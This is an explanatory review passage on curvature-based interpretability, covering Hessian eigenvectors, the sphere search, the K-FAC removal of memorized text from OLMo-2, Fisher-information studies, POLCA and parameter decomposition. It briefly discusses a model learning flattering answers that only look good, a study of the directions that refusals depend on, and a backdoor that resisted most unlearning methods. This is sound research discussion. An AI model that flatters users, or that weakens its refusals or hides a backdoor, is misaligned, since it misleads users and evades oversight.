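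In a regression task, Arjevani found exactly equal eigenvalues in the Hessian of the trained network itself, although its weights showed no corresponding symmetry. Within a group of equal eigenvalues, the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary, and within a group of nearly equal ones, small interactions can determine it. The size of the group in the classification example also depends on the number of classes, so it is not a measure of how many rules the network uses.

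A further difficulty is that eigenvectors can keep moving during training. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, followed the top three eigenvectors of small MNIST classifiers through 100,000 training steps. As a baseline for how far the leading eigenvector moved, they used the distance between the leading eigenvectors of two untrained networks with different random weights. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, the eigenvector partly stabilized, but under Adam it kept changing until it was almost unrelated to its earlier direction.

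The optimizer also affected how sparse the leading eigenvector was. With Adam, about ten of the network's roughly 100,000 weights dominated it, while with stochastic gradient descent it spread over more and more of them. The data and architecture were the same, so a sparse eigenvector is not by itself a sign that the network has a compact module.

Marjankowska and colleagues note that earlier studies found the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors to be much more stable than the individual vectors, which can rotate within it or swap places. Tracking a subspace would therefore be a better way to monitor a module during training. But a stable subspace may still contain both rules, as the plane of a and b does, and we would then still have to separate them.

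One could also use the Hessian to sort the weights themselves. CharlesR-W does this in *Hessian Dendrograms*, a code repository from a later round of the research programme in which Vaintrob and Rimsky worked. The method treats two weights as strongly linked if their entry in the Hessian is large, and repeatedly splits the network into groups where the links are weakest. In the three-weight network, this would correctly separate a from b. But suppose rule A depended on the sum of two weights p and q, and rule B on their difference. The mixed loss would be 2(p² + q²), which has no interaction between p and q, so the method would put them in separate groups even though each rule uses both.

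### Sloped canyons

These difficulties all concern the Hessian at a single point. Vaintrob and Rimsky's sloped canyons appear only farther from the minimum, where the loss is no longer quadratic. At a point in a canyon, every sideways step raises the loss, and only moving back toward the minimum lowers it.

The slope affects how a network comes to have two rules. If either rule alone were enough, the loss might look like a²b², which is zero along both axes, and the canyons would be flat. Gradient descent would then stop once it had learned one rule, because no slope would lead it toward the other. Networks with both rules would mostly have learned them at the same time. In a sloped canyon, a network can learn one rule first and then follow the canyon down to a point where it uses both. The circuits in the modular addition networks often formed in pairs or threes, which suggests that rules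 can be learned either together or one after another.

### The low-hanging fruit prior

Vaintrob and Rimsky call the tendency to learn easy pieces first the low-hanging fruit prior. A prior here is a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. This one conflicts with the common view that training tends to find simple solutions, because a solution assembled from easy pieces can be more complicated overall.

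A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training worked by guessing, and each weight had an even chance of being right. Finding a circuit of ten weights would take about 2¹⁰ (1,024) attempts, so finding two of them one after the other would take about 2,000. Finding a single circuit of 15 weights would take about 33,000. Training would therefore usually find the 20-weight solution first, although the 15-weight solution is simpler. This result depends on the first ten-weight circuit lowering the loss by itself, because otherwise training would not keep it.

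Vaintrob and Rimsky add that the difficulty of finding a circuit also depends on the shape of the landscape around it, because gradient descent does not guess at random. Vaintrob said in a discussion of the idea that they had no explicit measure of complexity that would produce this prior. The prior is therefore a qualitative expectation that networks should tend to contain many shallow circuits working in parallel. Deep computations remain possible, since later circuits can build on the outputs of earlier ones.

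In the image experiment, the network learned the two rules at similar rates, and the digit rule seemed more stable. These results agree with the prediction, but they are a weak test of it because Vaintrob and Rimsky deliberately made the rules about equally complex. An experiment in which one rule was simpler overall and the other was easier to learn in pieces would test the disagreement with the simplicity view more directly.

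If the prior is roughly right, many networks contain several modules to find, which is encouraging for unsupervised discovery. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that most large circuits that formed in their small models survived to the end of training. They expect this to be less true of networks with few spare weights, where new circuits may overwrite old ones.

### The sphere search

The sphere search was an attempt to find a module using only the mixed loss. A second neural network, built on top of the first, controls how the first network's weights move away from the minimum along certain Hessian eigenvectors. As the distance grows, it becomes harder to keep all the modules working. At some point this was expected to become impossible, so that one module would break while the others survived. The broken module would then show which directions belong together.

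Vaintrob and Rimsky published no equations for the search, but a variant of the three-weight network shows how such a break can come about. Let the mixed loss be

L = 2(a² + b²) − ab + a²b²

The last term produces canyons along the two axes. Close to the minimum, the term −ab makes damaging both rules together raise the loss slightly less than damaging one alone. For each distance from the minimum, we can look for the point with the lowest loss.

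| Distance | Lowest point (a, b) | Loss there | Loss halfway between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | (1.46, 0.34) | 4.25 | 4.64 |
| 3 | (3.00, 0.17) | 17.75 | 33.75 |

Up to a distance of one, the lowest point lies exactly halfway between the axes, and both rules are damaged equally. Beyond that distance, damaging one rule and sparing the other gives a lower loss, and at a distance of three the lowest point is almost on rule A's axis. The loss is symmetric in a and b, so there is an equally low point close to rule B's axis, and which of the two a search would reach is a matter of chance. Physicists call this kind of change symmetry breaking, as do Vaintrob and Rimsky. The calculation recovers the axes of the two rules almost exactly without using data for the separate rules.

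Vaintrob and Rimsky tested the search on modular addition, where they knew what the modules should look like. Each circuit places the numbers on a circle, and their figure shows four of these circles. After the search had moved the weights by 10 units, all four were still recognizable. After 15 units, only one had broken, and they say the directions belonging to its circuit could then be extracted. Moving the weights further damaged that circuit more, until the network settled into another stable configuration.

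This is the project's most direct evidence that a method can separate modules without labels for them, but it is thin. The published result is a single picture, and Vaintrob and Rimsky write that they failed many times, in many different settings, before the search worked. They could recognize the broken circuit because they already knew to look for circles. In a network with unknown modules, someone would still have to work out what had broken, for example by comparing the outputs of the damaged and undamaged networks on many inputs.

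The order in which modules break could also be a problem. In the example with a and b, the two rules contribute equally. If rule A contributed less on the training data, moving along its axis would raise the loss less, and the search would tend to break A first. To find the remaining modules, one would have to run the search again while protecting those already found, but Vaintrob and Rimsky describe only one break.

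### What they published about the search

A reader could not reproduce the sphere search from their description. It leaves out which eigenvectors the search uses, what the second network is trained to do, what a unit of deformation measures, and how to extract the directions once a circuit has broken. They promised to explain these in a later instalment, along with the mathematics behind the claim that the modules are independent.

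Some of the missing detail may be in their code. Rimsky's GitHub profile, nrimsky, lists a public repository of exploratory work on loss landscapes, phase transitions and steering between generalizations. In October 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel mentioned in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* that another write-up on modular addition circuits was in progress. No full account of the search seems to have followed.

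Their next joint project, at a hackathon that same month, was *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. It estimates a single number for the complexity of a trained network, and that number cannot separate one module from another. Rimsky (who now publishes as Nina Panickssery) and Vaintrob describe the accompanying code in *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*. The code also tracks how the circuits for different frequencies develop during training, but it does so by projecting the network onto frequencies that the researchers already know to look for, so it does not replace the search.

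### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights. CharlesR-W puts its size at 72 gigabytes for a modular addition network with about 95,000 weights. At the same precision, a network with a billion weights would need eight billion gigabytes. Arjevani describes the exact calculation as prohibitively difficult for full-scale networks.

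Fortunately, one can find the top eigenvectors without ever storing the matrix. *Recipe: Hessian eigenvector computation for PyTorch models* explains the standard method, which needs only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number, and ∇L is the gradient that training computes anyway. Software for training networks can also calculate the product exactly. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian makes its components along the steepest directions grow fastest. If two eigenvalues are 100 and 1, three multiplications enlarge the first component a million times more than the second. The Lanczos method combines the vectors from successive multiplications to obtain several top eigenvectors at once. CharlesR-W used this method to compute the 200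 largest and 200 smallest eigenvalues of the modular addition network's Hessian at checkpoints throughout training. The whole experiment took about nine hours.

Even so, Vaintrob and Rimsky estimate that the compute needed to find the eigenvalues grows very roughly with the square of the number of weights, while training compute grows roughly linearly. By that estimate, a network ten times as large would take a hundred times as long to analyse. Storage also remains a problem when a module has many directions. For two modules of a hundred directions each in a network of a billion weights, the eigenvectors alone would take up 800 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

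As a remedy, they suggested analysing one part of a large network at a time, such as a single layer or a subspace that another interpretability method has marked as important. They expected the methods that use examples of known rules to keep much of their effectiveness under this restriction, but had not tested this. A module that spans several layers would be harder to find this way, since its parts would appear in separate analyses. Later researchers have analysed full-sized language models using approximations of the curvature that need less compute.

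Of all their methods, Vaintrob and Rimsky least expected the sphere search to work on large models. They did expect it to work on medium-sized image classifiers, and their results on the digit-and-pattern network were promising but inconclusive. They also thought it could help alignment more than their other methods, since in principle people could run it throughout training to catch new ways of generalizing as they appear.

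## Telling memorized from shared structure by curvature

The clearest success for a curvature method without labels is in a language model with seven billion weights, far larger than Vaintrob and Rimsky's network. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to find the directions in the model's weights used mainly to recite memorized text. They averaged curvature over ordinary text, without marking any of it as memorized.

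### Why averaging reverses the picture

Individual examples that a network has memorized tend to have high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), researchers gave random labels to 1–10% of the images in a data set and trained a network until it fitted them. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the data set. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. When such a model begins to memorize, the images it copies have higher curvature than others, but you can't tell from an image's curvature how often the model will copy it.

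The 2023 experiment measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels, whereas Merullo and colleagues measure it with respect to the weights. Both rely on the intuition that a network that has stored one exact example will fail on it if the pixels or weights change slightly.

Suppose a network has memorized 100 examples. Each example has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that example and zero on the other 99. The network also has one direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 5 on each. On any single example, that example's own direction has 20 times the curvature of the shared one. Averaged over all 100 examples, however, each memorized direction has a curvature of 1, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 5.

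The argument assumes that memorized examples do not share directions. If 20 of the 100 examples were copies of one passage, the curvature along that passage's direction would average 20, and it would rank above the shared direction. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that memorized examples correspond to mutually perpendicular directions of the Hessian, but acknowledges that word-for-word memorization in language models may involve other mechanisms.

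### How K-FAC works

K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes along each direction in its weights, averaged over a data sample. The Fisher matrix plays the same role here as the Hessian. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed K-FAC to speed up training.

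For a weight matrix W with incoming activations a and output gradients g, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for two weights, ij and kl, is the average of the product of their gradients, and K-FAC splits that average in two:

average(gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average(gᵢgₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ)

The two averages on the right are entries of the matrices G and A. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has four million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 16 trillion entries, while A and G together have only 17 million.

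The split is exact only if the activations and gradients vary independently. Suppose a² is 4 and g² is 0 on half the inputs, and a² is 0 and g² is 4 on the other half. The true average of g²a² is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages and gets 2 × 2 = 4. Martens and Grosse call the split "a major approximation" and do not expect it to be exact in any realistic case. In a small network where they could compute the exact matrix, K-FAC reproduced its coarse structure.

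For eigenvectors u of G and v of A, the coefficient C = uᵀWv measures how much of the direction uvᵀ the matrix W contains. Merullo and colleagues sort these directions by their estimated curvature λμ, which they call curvature mass, and keep the highest ones until these account for a chosen share of the total. They set the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into a weight matrix.

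The table shows the procedure for a matrix with four weights. Here G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, A has eigenvalues 6 and 3, and the cut keeps at least 60% of the mass.

| Direction | Curvature mass | Cumulative share | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 4 × 6 = 24 | 53% | 2 | 2 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 × 3 = 12 | 80% | −1 | −1 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 × 6 = 6 | 93% | 3 | 0 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

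The edit chooses what to keep by curvature alone, so it removes even the largest coefficient in the matrix. It also changes the weights by a large amount, but curvature describes the loss only for small changes. *Interpreting Complexity* criticizes Hessian-based accounts of memorization for relying on this local approximation and for depending on how the weights are parameterized. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the edit removes the right things.

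### Removing memorized text from a language model

Merullo and colleagues chose OLMo-2 7B because its training text is public, so they could look for passages the model had memorized. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), continued with exactly the next 48. To compute A and G, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. They analysed only the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

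Before editing anything, they checked whether memorized and ordinary text activate the eigenvectors of A differently depending on curvature. At layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the eigenvectors were on average 23.1% stronger for memorized text. Along the steepest tenth, they were 26% stronger for ordinary text. In the bands between, the difference shifted toward ordinary text as curvature increased, as expected.

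For the edit, they kept 60% of the curvature mass in two of the three weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024). BalancedSubnet requires a list of memorized passages and learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on those passages, with a penalty for switching off weights the model uses for other text.

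The comparison also included singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into components ordered by size. Dropping the smallest components requires no data. The test used memorized training passages that BalancedSubnet had not seen and historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

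| Method | Passages still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the more informative test because they differ from the passages BalancedSubnet was trained to suppress. BalancedSubnet had apparently learned to suppress one kind of memorized text, while the K-FAC edit also suppressed other kinds. When given the start of a memorized passage, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often repeated the word "measure" over and over.

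The SVD row weakens the case for curvature, because SVD ignores curvature and did about as well. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a weight matrix may put its largest components along the directions that activations use most, so that SVD finds similar directions by accident. K-FAC was more clearly ahead in OLMo-2 1B, where the model still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit, compared with 39.6% after SVD and 57% after BalancedSubnet.

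K-FAC also did better than SVD in vision transformers, image classifiers that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of the images. Both edits cut the share of these images that got the memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%. But the share that got their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5% with K-FAC and to 58.9% with SVD. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD. A model trained without random labels reached 77.2%. The separation between memorized and ordinary images depended on the training recipe, and was usually sharper with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

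The directions and their order come from unlabelled text, but the researchers used some labelled data, passages known to be memorized, to decide which layers to edit and how much to cut. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, Goodfire expects that statistics of the data could eventually replace these passages.

The edit also did not erase all the memorized text it suppressed. When the researchers shifted where the prompt began within a passage, the average length of text they could extract word for word rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. With BalancedSubnet, it rose from 4.6 to 9.8. Merullo and colleagues warn that memorized text would probably return after further training.

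### Arithmetic and facts

The edit damaged some skills much more than others. The table gives accuracy in percent on a selection of tests.

| Test | No edit | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
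| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |

Most logical tasks kept 95–106% of their original scores, but accuracy at judging whether a set of directions leads back to the start fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. BalancedSubnet preserved recall and arithmetic better because it had a list of what to remove.

The edited model's errors in mathematics were mostly in the calculation. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160, in the same words as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

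Accuracy fell most on rare facts. For naming a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The averaging argument predicts this, because a fact that comes up often adds to the average many times. The curvature order therefore seems to reflect how widely the model uses a direction, which only partly matches the difference between memorizing and reasoning.

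Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorized sums or has a precise arithmetic procedure that few inputs use. Goodfire later found that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers on several circles at once, which makes the second explanation plausible, at least for that model. Average curvature would be low in both cases, so someone who deleted flat directions to remove unwanted behavior could also delete a sound but specialized method.

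### Random images and wrong labels in a small network

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea in networks small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs until it fitted every training example. In one version they added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to the training set, and in another they mislabeled 10% of the photographs. After training, they kept only the part of each layer's weights along the top k Fisher eigenvectors.

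Whether the noise images could be separated from the photographs depended on the layer. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, while the network still got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together at every k, so no choice of k could separate them. Someone using the method has to find out which layers allow a separation.

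Wrong labels were harder to remove. In the first layer, the top eigenvectors favoured correctly labelled photographs, but the cut did not completely remove the memorized labels. Even so, the edited network gave the mislabelled photographs their true labels well above chance, so it had kept some ability to recognise them despite having learned the wrong labels.

The researchers also measured which examples contribute to the curvature of each direction in the first layer. Photographs dominated the steep directions and noise images dominated the flat ones, as expected from the averaging argument. But correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across all directions, probably because a mislabelled photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and so uses many of the same directions as other photographs.

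The noise images evidently shared directions with one another more than the simple argument assumes. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine steepest directions computed from a single noise image, average accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%.

To see when removing flat directions helps, Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model with r useful features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that identify an example but carry no information about its correct label. Given n training examples with some wrong labels, the model uses the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting them after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

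N × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where N is the total variance of the label errors. With 10 useful features and 100 barcodes, this is 11% of N for 1,000 examples and 1% for 10,000.

The formula assumes that one can tell barcodes from useful features. In the version with 1,000 examples, each barcode has a variance of 1, and the eigenvectors mix barcodes with any useful feature whose variance is below about 1.32. Cutting the flat directions then also removes some useful information. Cutting nothing gives the best predictions when few labels are wrong, and an intermediate cut is best only at higher error rates. The arithmetic and rare facts that OLMo-2 lost may be weak but useful features like these.

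### Memorized tasks

An experiment with small transformers comes closer to a choice between two general strategies. Bernstein and colleagues gave each transformer a series of examples (x, y), where y = w·x for some hidden list of numbers w, and had it predict the next y. A model can infer w from the examples, which works even for a w that wasn't in its training data. If training uses only a limited set of lists, the model can memorize them instead. The models first learned to handle new lists, then lost much of that ability as they memorized the training lists.

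Keeping only the top Fisher directions in the MLP layer of the second block recovered about half of the performance on new lists that the models had lost since their peak earlier in training. It also made them worse on the memorized lists. In every other layer, the same cut harmed performance on both memorized and new lists.

This result is more encouraging for finding generalizations than the removal of noise images, because the cut changed how the models handle a whole class of new problems. But each memorized list is useful for only a fraction of the training examples, so the averaging argument still applies. Discovering that this layer is the right one to cut also requires new lists.

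### Clean data as a form of supervision

The Fisher matrix, like the Hessian, depends on the data sample used to compute it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses this dependence to find the directions to which a language model's refusals are most sensitive. It computes the Fisher information on harmful requests paired with refusals.

The dependence on the sample was a problem in the experiments with wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues computed the matrix from correctly labelled photographs only, the top directions of the whole network captured the true task, and the network began to ignore the wrong labels. When the sample also included mislabelled photographs, the top directions of the whole network no longer separated the true task from the wrong labels. The separation also became much weaker in a late convolutional layer, though some remained in the first layer.

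Suppose a memorized direction has a curvature of 20 on each mislabelled photograph and 0 on the rest, while a useful direction has a curvature of 1.5 on every photograph. If 10% of the sample is mislabelled, the memorized direction has an average curvature of 2 and the useful one 1.5, so the cut protects the memorized direction first. If the mislabelled photographs are removed beforehand, the memorized direction's average falls to 0 and the useful one's stays at 1.5.

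When the method requires a clean sample, only the calculation of the matrix is unsupervised. The calculation never uses the training labels, but someone has to know which labels are wrong to leave those photographs out, and that knowledge determines which directions rank highest. The OLMo-2 experiment depended less on such knowledge because its statistics came from a random sample of training text, in which memorized passages were presumably a small part and mostly different from one another. A random sample might work less well for removing an unwanted habit, since a habit that earned high ratings throughout training would appear throughout the sample too.

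### When both rules are shared

Averaging curvature over examples can separate memorized from shared structure because they differ in how many examples use a direction. Two rules that both generalize may not differ in this way. In the dog classifier, suppose the snout rule has a curvature of 5 on every photograph and the ear rule has 4. Their averages are then 5 and 4, and both rank near the top. We learn from their order only that the network depends somewhat more on snouts. Any curvature cutoff high enough to remove the ear rule would also remove every flatter direction, including those for rare breeds.

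The same applies to a language model that has learned both to help people and to produce answers that look good. Both rules affect nearly every answer, so the K-FAC edit would probably keep both. It could even favour the unwanted one, because flattery can apply to every conversation while careful arithmetic matters in only a few. A rule that no input in the sample triggers looks flat, whether or not anyone wants it.

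A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails in the real world, such as recognising an animal by its usual background. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that image classifiers spread shortcuts across the whole network. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and later layers mostly by losing the features that would have worked. The best layers to correct also vary with the data set and the architecture. Editing a few chosen layers, as Merullo and colleagues did for memorized text, may therefore work less well for shortcuts.

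A rule may be hard to remove even with labelled examples of it. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained small language models on text with two kinds of planted flaw. Some passages had random alterations, which the models had to memorize one by one, and others had a backdoor, a consistent rule by which a trigger makes the model repeat a particular token. The models learned the backdoor faster than the random alterations. All 11 removal methods were given examples of what to remove, and all cut recitation of the random alterations from 13% to below 1.5%. Only BalancedSubnet succeeded on the backdoor. The other ten left at least 93% of the backdoored passages intact, and a method that used an approximate Hessian left all of them.

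## Finding learned skills from training history, kernels and weight decomposition

A Hessian eigenvector can mix two rules because the Hessian is an average over all the examples at one moment in training. The average leaves out information that could separate the rules, such as when the network learned each one and which examples depend on it. Several groups have used this kind of information to divide up what a network has learned.

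### Skills that appear at different times

The loss usually falls smoothly during training, but a smooth curve can be the sum of many sudden drops, one for each skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for these drops with POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), which splits the loss by example and by direction in weight space.

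The first step is to collect the directions. At regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network from different points in training, POLCA computes the top Hessian eigenvector among the directions perpendicular to those it already has, and adds it to the set. Then, for each example x and each direction v, it estimates how much of the change in the example's loss came from movement along v:

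change along v ≈ ⟨v, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨v, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along v, and the second is how far training moved the weights along v. An extra term corrects for curvature but makes little difference in practice.

Suppose a training step increases weight a by 0.1 and weight b by 0.2. One example's loss falls by 3 per unit increase in a and by 1 per unit increase in b, so it drops by 0.3 through a and 0.2 through b. Another example's loss falls by 1 and 2 per unit, so it drops by 0.1 and 0.4. Both losses drop by 0.5, so their ordinary loss curves look the same, even though the two examples rely on different weights.

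Adding up these changes over time gives every example one curve per direction. The researchers then discard directions along which the average loss rose over training as a whole, because these mostly reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, they also discard the examples whose own loss rose along it. Finally, they group examples with similar curves, separately for each direction.

The first test of POLCA used 50 directions and a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each output digit has its own loss curve, so grouping the plain curves already separates the digit positions. Carrying a one from the previous digit is harder to find. For each method, the table gives the share of carries in its purest cluster and the share of its clusters with a sudden drop after the overall loss had levelled off.

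| Curves used for grouping | Carries in purest cluster | Clusters with a late drop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change assigned to single weights (an earlier method) | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |

In random sums, about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so the plain loss curves did little better than chance. The purest POLCA cluster contained about 74% of the carries, excluding examples the grouping program treated as outliers.

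The last row is surprising because random directions are unrelated to curvature, yet they still gave a cluster with 90% carries. Timing may explain this. A random direction mixes all the skills, but if the model learns to carry after it learns other skills, the loss on examples with carries will also drop later along that direction. The Hessian eigenvectors helped much more with finding late drops.

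Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label, meaning one that needs at most two parts of speech. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the loss on similar phrases in lists moved in opposite ways, as one would expect if two rules were competing. The researchers compared POLCA's directions with random ones only on arithmetic, so we don't know how many grammatical clusters random directions would have produced in English.

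POLCA has only worked on small models so far, and it needs frequent checkpoints. For the addition model, the researchers recorded losses every 20 training steps. The directions are also perpendicular, so they cannot match two skills whose directions overlap. Kangaslahti and colleagues call the best choice of directions an open question.

A more basic limitation is that POLCA groups examples. It would probably not separate Vaintrob and Rimsky's digit and pattern rules, which their network learned at similar rates from images that contained both clues.

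### Eigenvectors that score examples

The empirical neural tangent kernel is a table that compares every pair of examples. For a network with a single output f, its entry for examples x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ)

where the sum runs over all the weights W_μ. The entry is large when a weight change that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. An eigenvector of this table gives each example a number, so we can read it as a candidate feature. In a dog classifier, for instance, one eigenvector might give high scores to photographs in which the ears are visible.

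The kernel and the Hessian are both built from the matrix of derivatives J, which has one row per example and one column per weight. The kernel is K = JJᵀ, and the Hessian in McDougall and colleagues' formula is proportional to JᵀJ. The two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and every kernel eigenvector u corresponds to a weight direction Jᵀu. The kernel therefore shows the same structure more readably, but its eigenvectors, like the Hessian's, can mix two rules that have equal eigenvalues.

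Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the kernel on networks that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. One network, which has a single hidden layer, uses all 14 available frequencies. Two groups of 56 eigenvectors stood out in its kernel. The first group matched waves in a and b, and the second matched waves in their sum and difference. The second group's overlap with the 28 waves in the sum was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

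The first group existed before training because it follows from the way the network encodes its inputs. A match with the right features is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned them. The second group's match with the sum waves grew during training, fastest around the start of grokking.

Lin also trained a small transformer that used just two frequencies, 1 and 12. The leading eigenvectors for several of its weight matrices matched the waves at those frequencies, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, so the method found the frequencies this particular network used. But the overlap was measured against both frequencies together, so it does not show whether any single eigenvector belongs to a single circuit.

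Lin tested the kernel on ordinary language using Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, and 1,024 excerpts from simple stories. She computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers and looked for the ones that best indicated grammatical features of the next word. She compared these with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features. Its best eigenvector for nouns ranked an example with a noun above one without a noun 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for PCA. For plurals, the figures were 80% and 72%.

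The kernel calculation used no grammatical labels, but Lin needed them to pick the best of 450 eigenvectors. Someone searching for an unknown rule would have to inspect the eigenvectors one by one. Lin also calls the results correlational, because she did not change the model along these directions to see whether its behaviour changed.

### Parts that need not be perpendicular

Eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular, but the directions of two rules may not be. Suppose half the inputs to a network depend on rule A, whose direction is (1, 0), and the other half on rule B, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8). If both rules have the same curvature on their own inputs, the eigenvectors of the average are about (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). The first lies halfway between the two rules. Describing any one input takes both eigenvectors but only one of the rule directions. A method that minimizes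 the number of directions used per input will therefore favor the rule directions over the eigenvectors.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey built a method on this idea in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025). For each input, they compute the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with a reference output. They then search for a set of weight directions that can reconstruct each input's gradient using only a few directions at a time. In toy models with known subnetworks, the method recovered those subnetworks almost perfectly.

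Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, whereas gradients describe only small changes to them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, also require each part to be as simple as possible and only a few parts to be needed for any given input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute needed for the search. Each part is a direction uvᵀ in one weight matrix, the same form that K-FAC uses, but the parts don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A helper network estimates how necessary each part is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0.3, the method multiplies the part by a random number between 0.3 and 1 and checks that the output hardly changes. Training rewards low estimates, which pushes the method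 to explain every input with few parts.

The random shrinking helps detect parts whose effects cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged even though the network uses both. Shrinking them by different amounts changes the score.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Besides random shrinking, they searched for the combination of changes that damaged the output most. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

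The description is still incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts supposedly needed for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was fairly robust to a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but a 160-step search ruined the predictions. They add that complete robustness to such searches is not necessarily desirable.

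These parts are small, so a whole rule may consist of many of them, which then have to be grouped. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* reports that grouping parts by how often the network uses them together recovered the known mechanisms of a small network. Grouping them by similarity under the Fisher information did not, though Mayner had expected that to be the best guide.

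### Larger models

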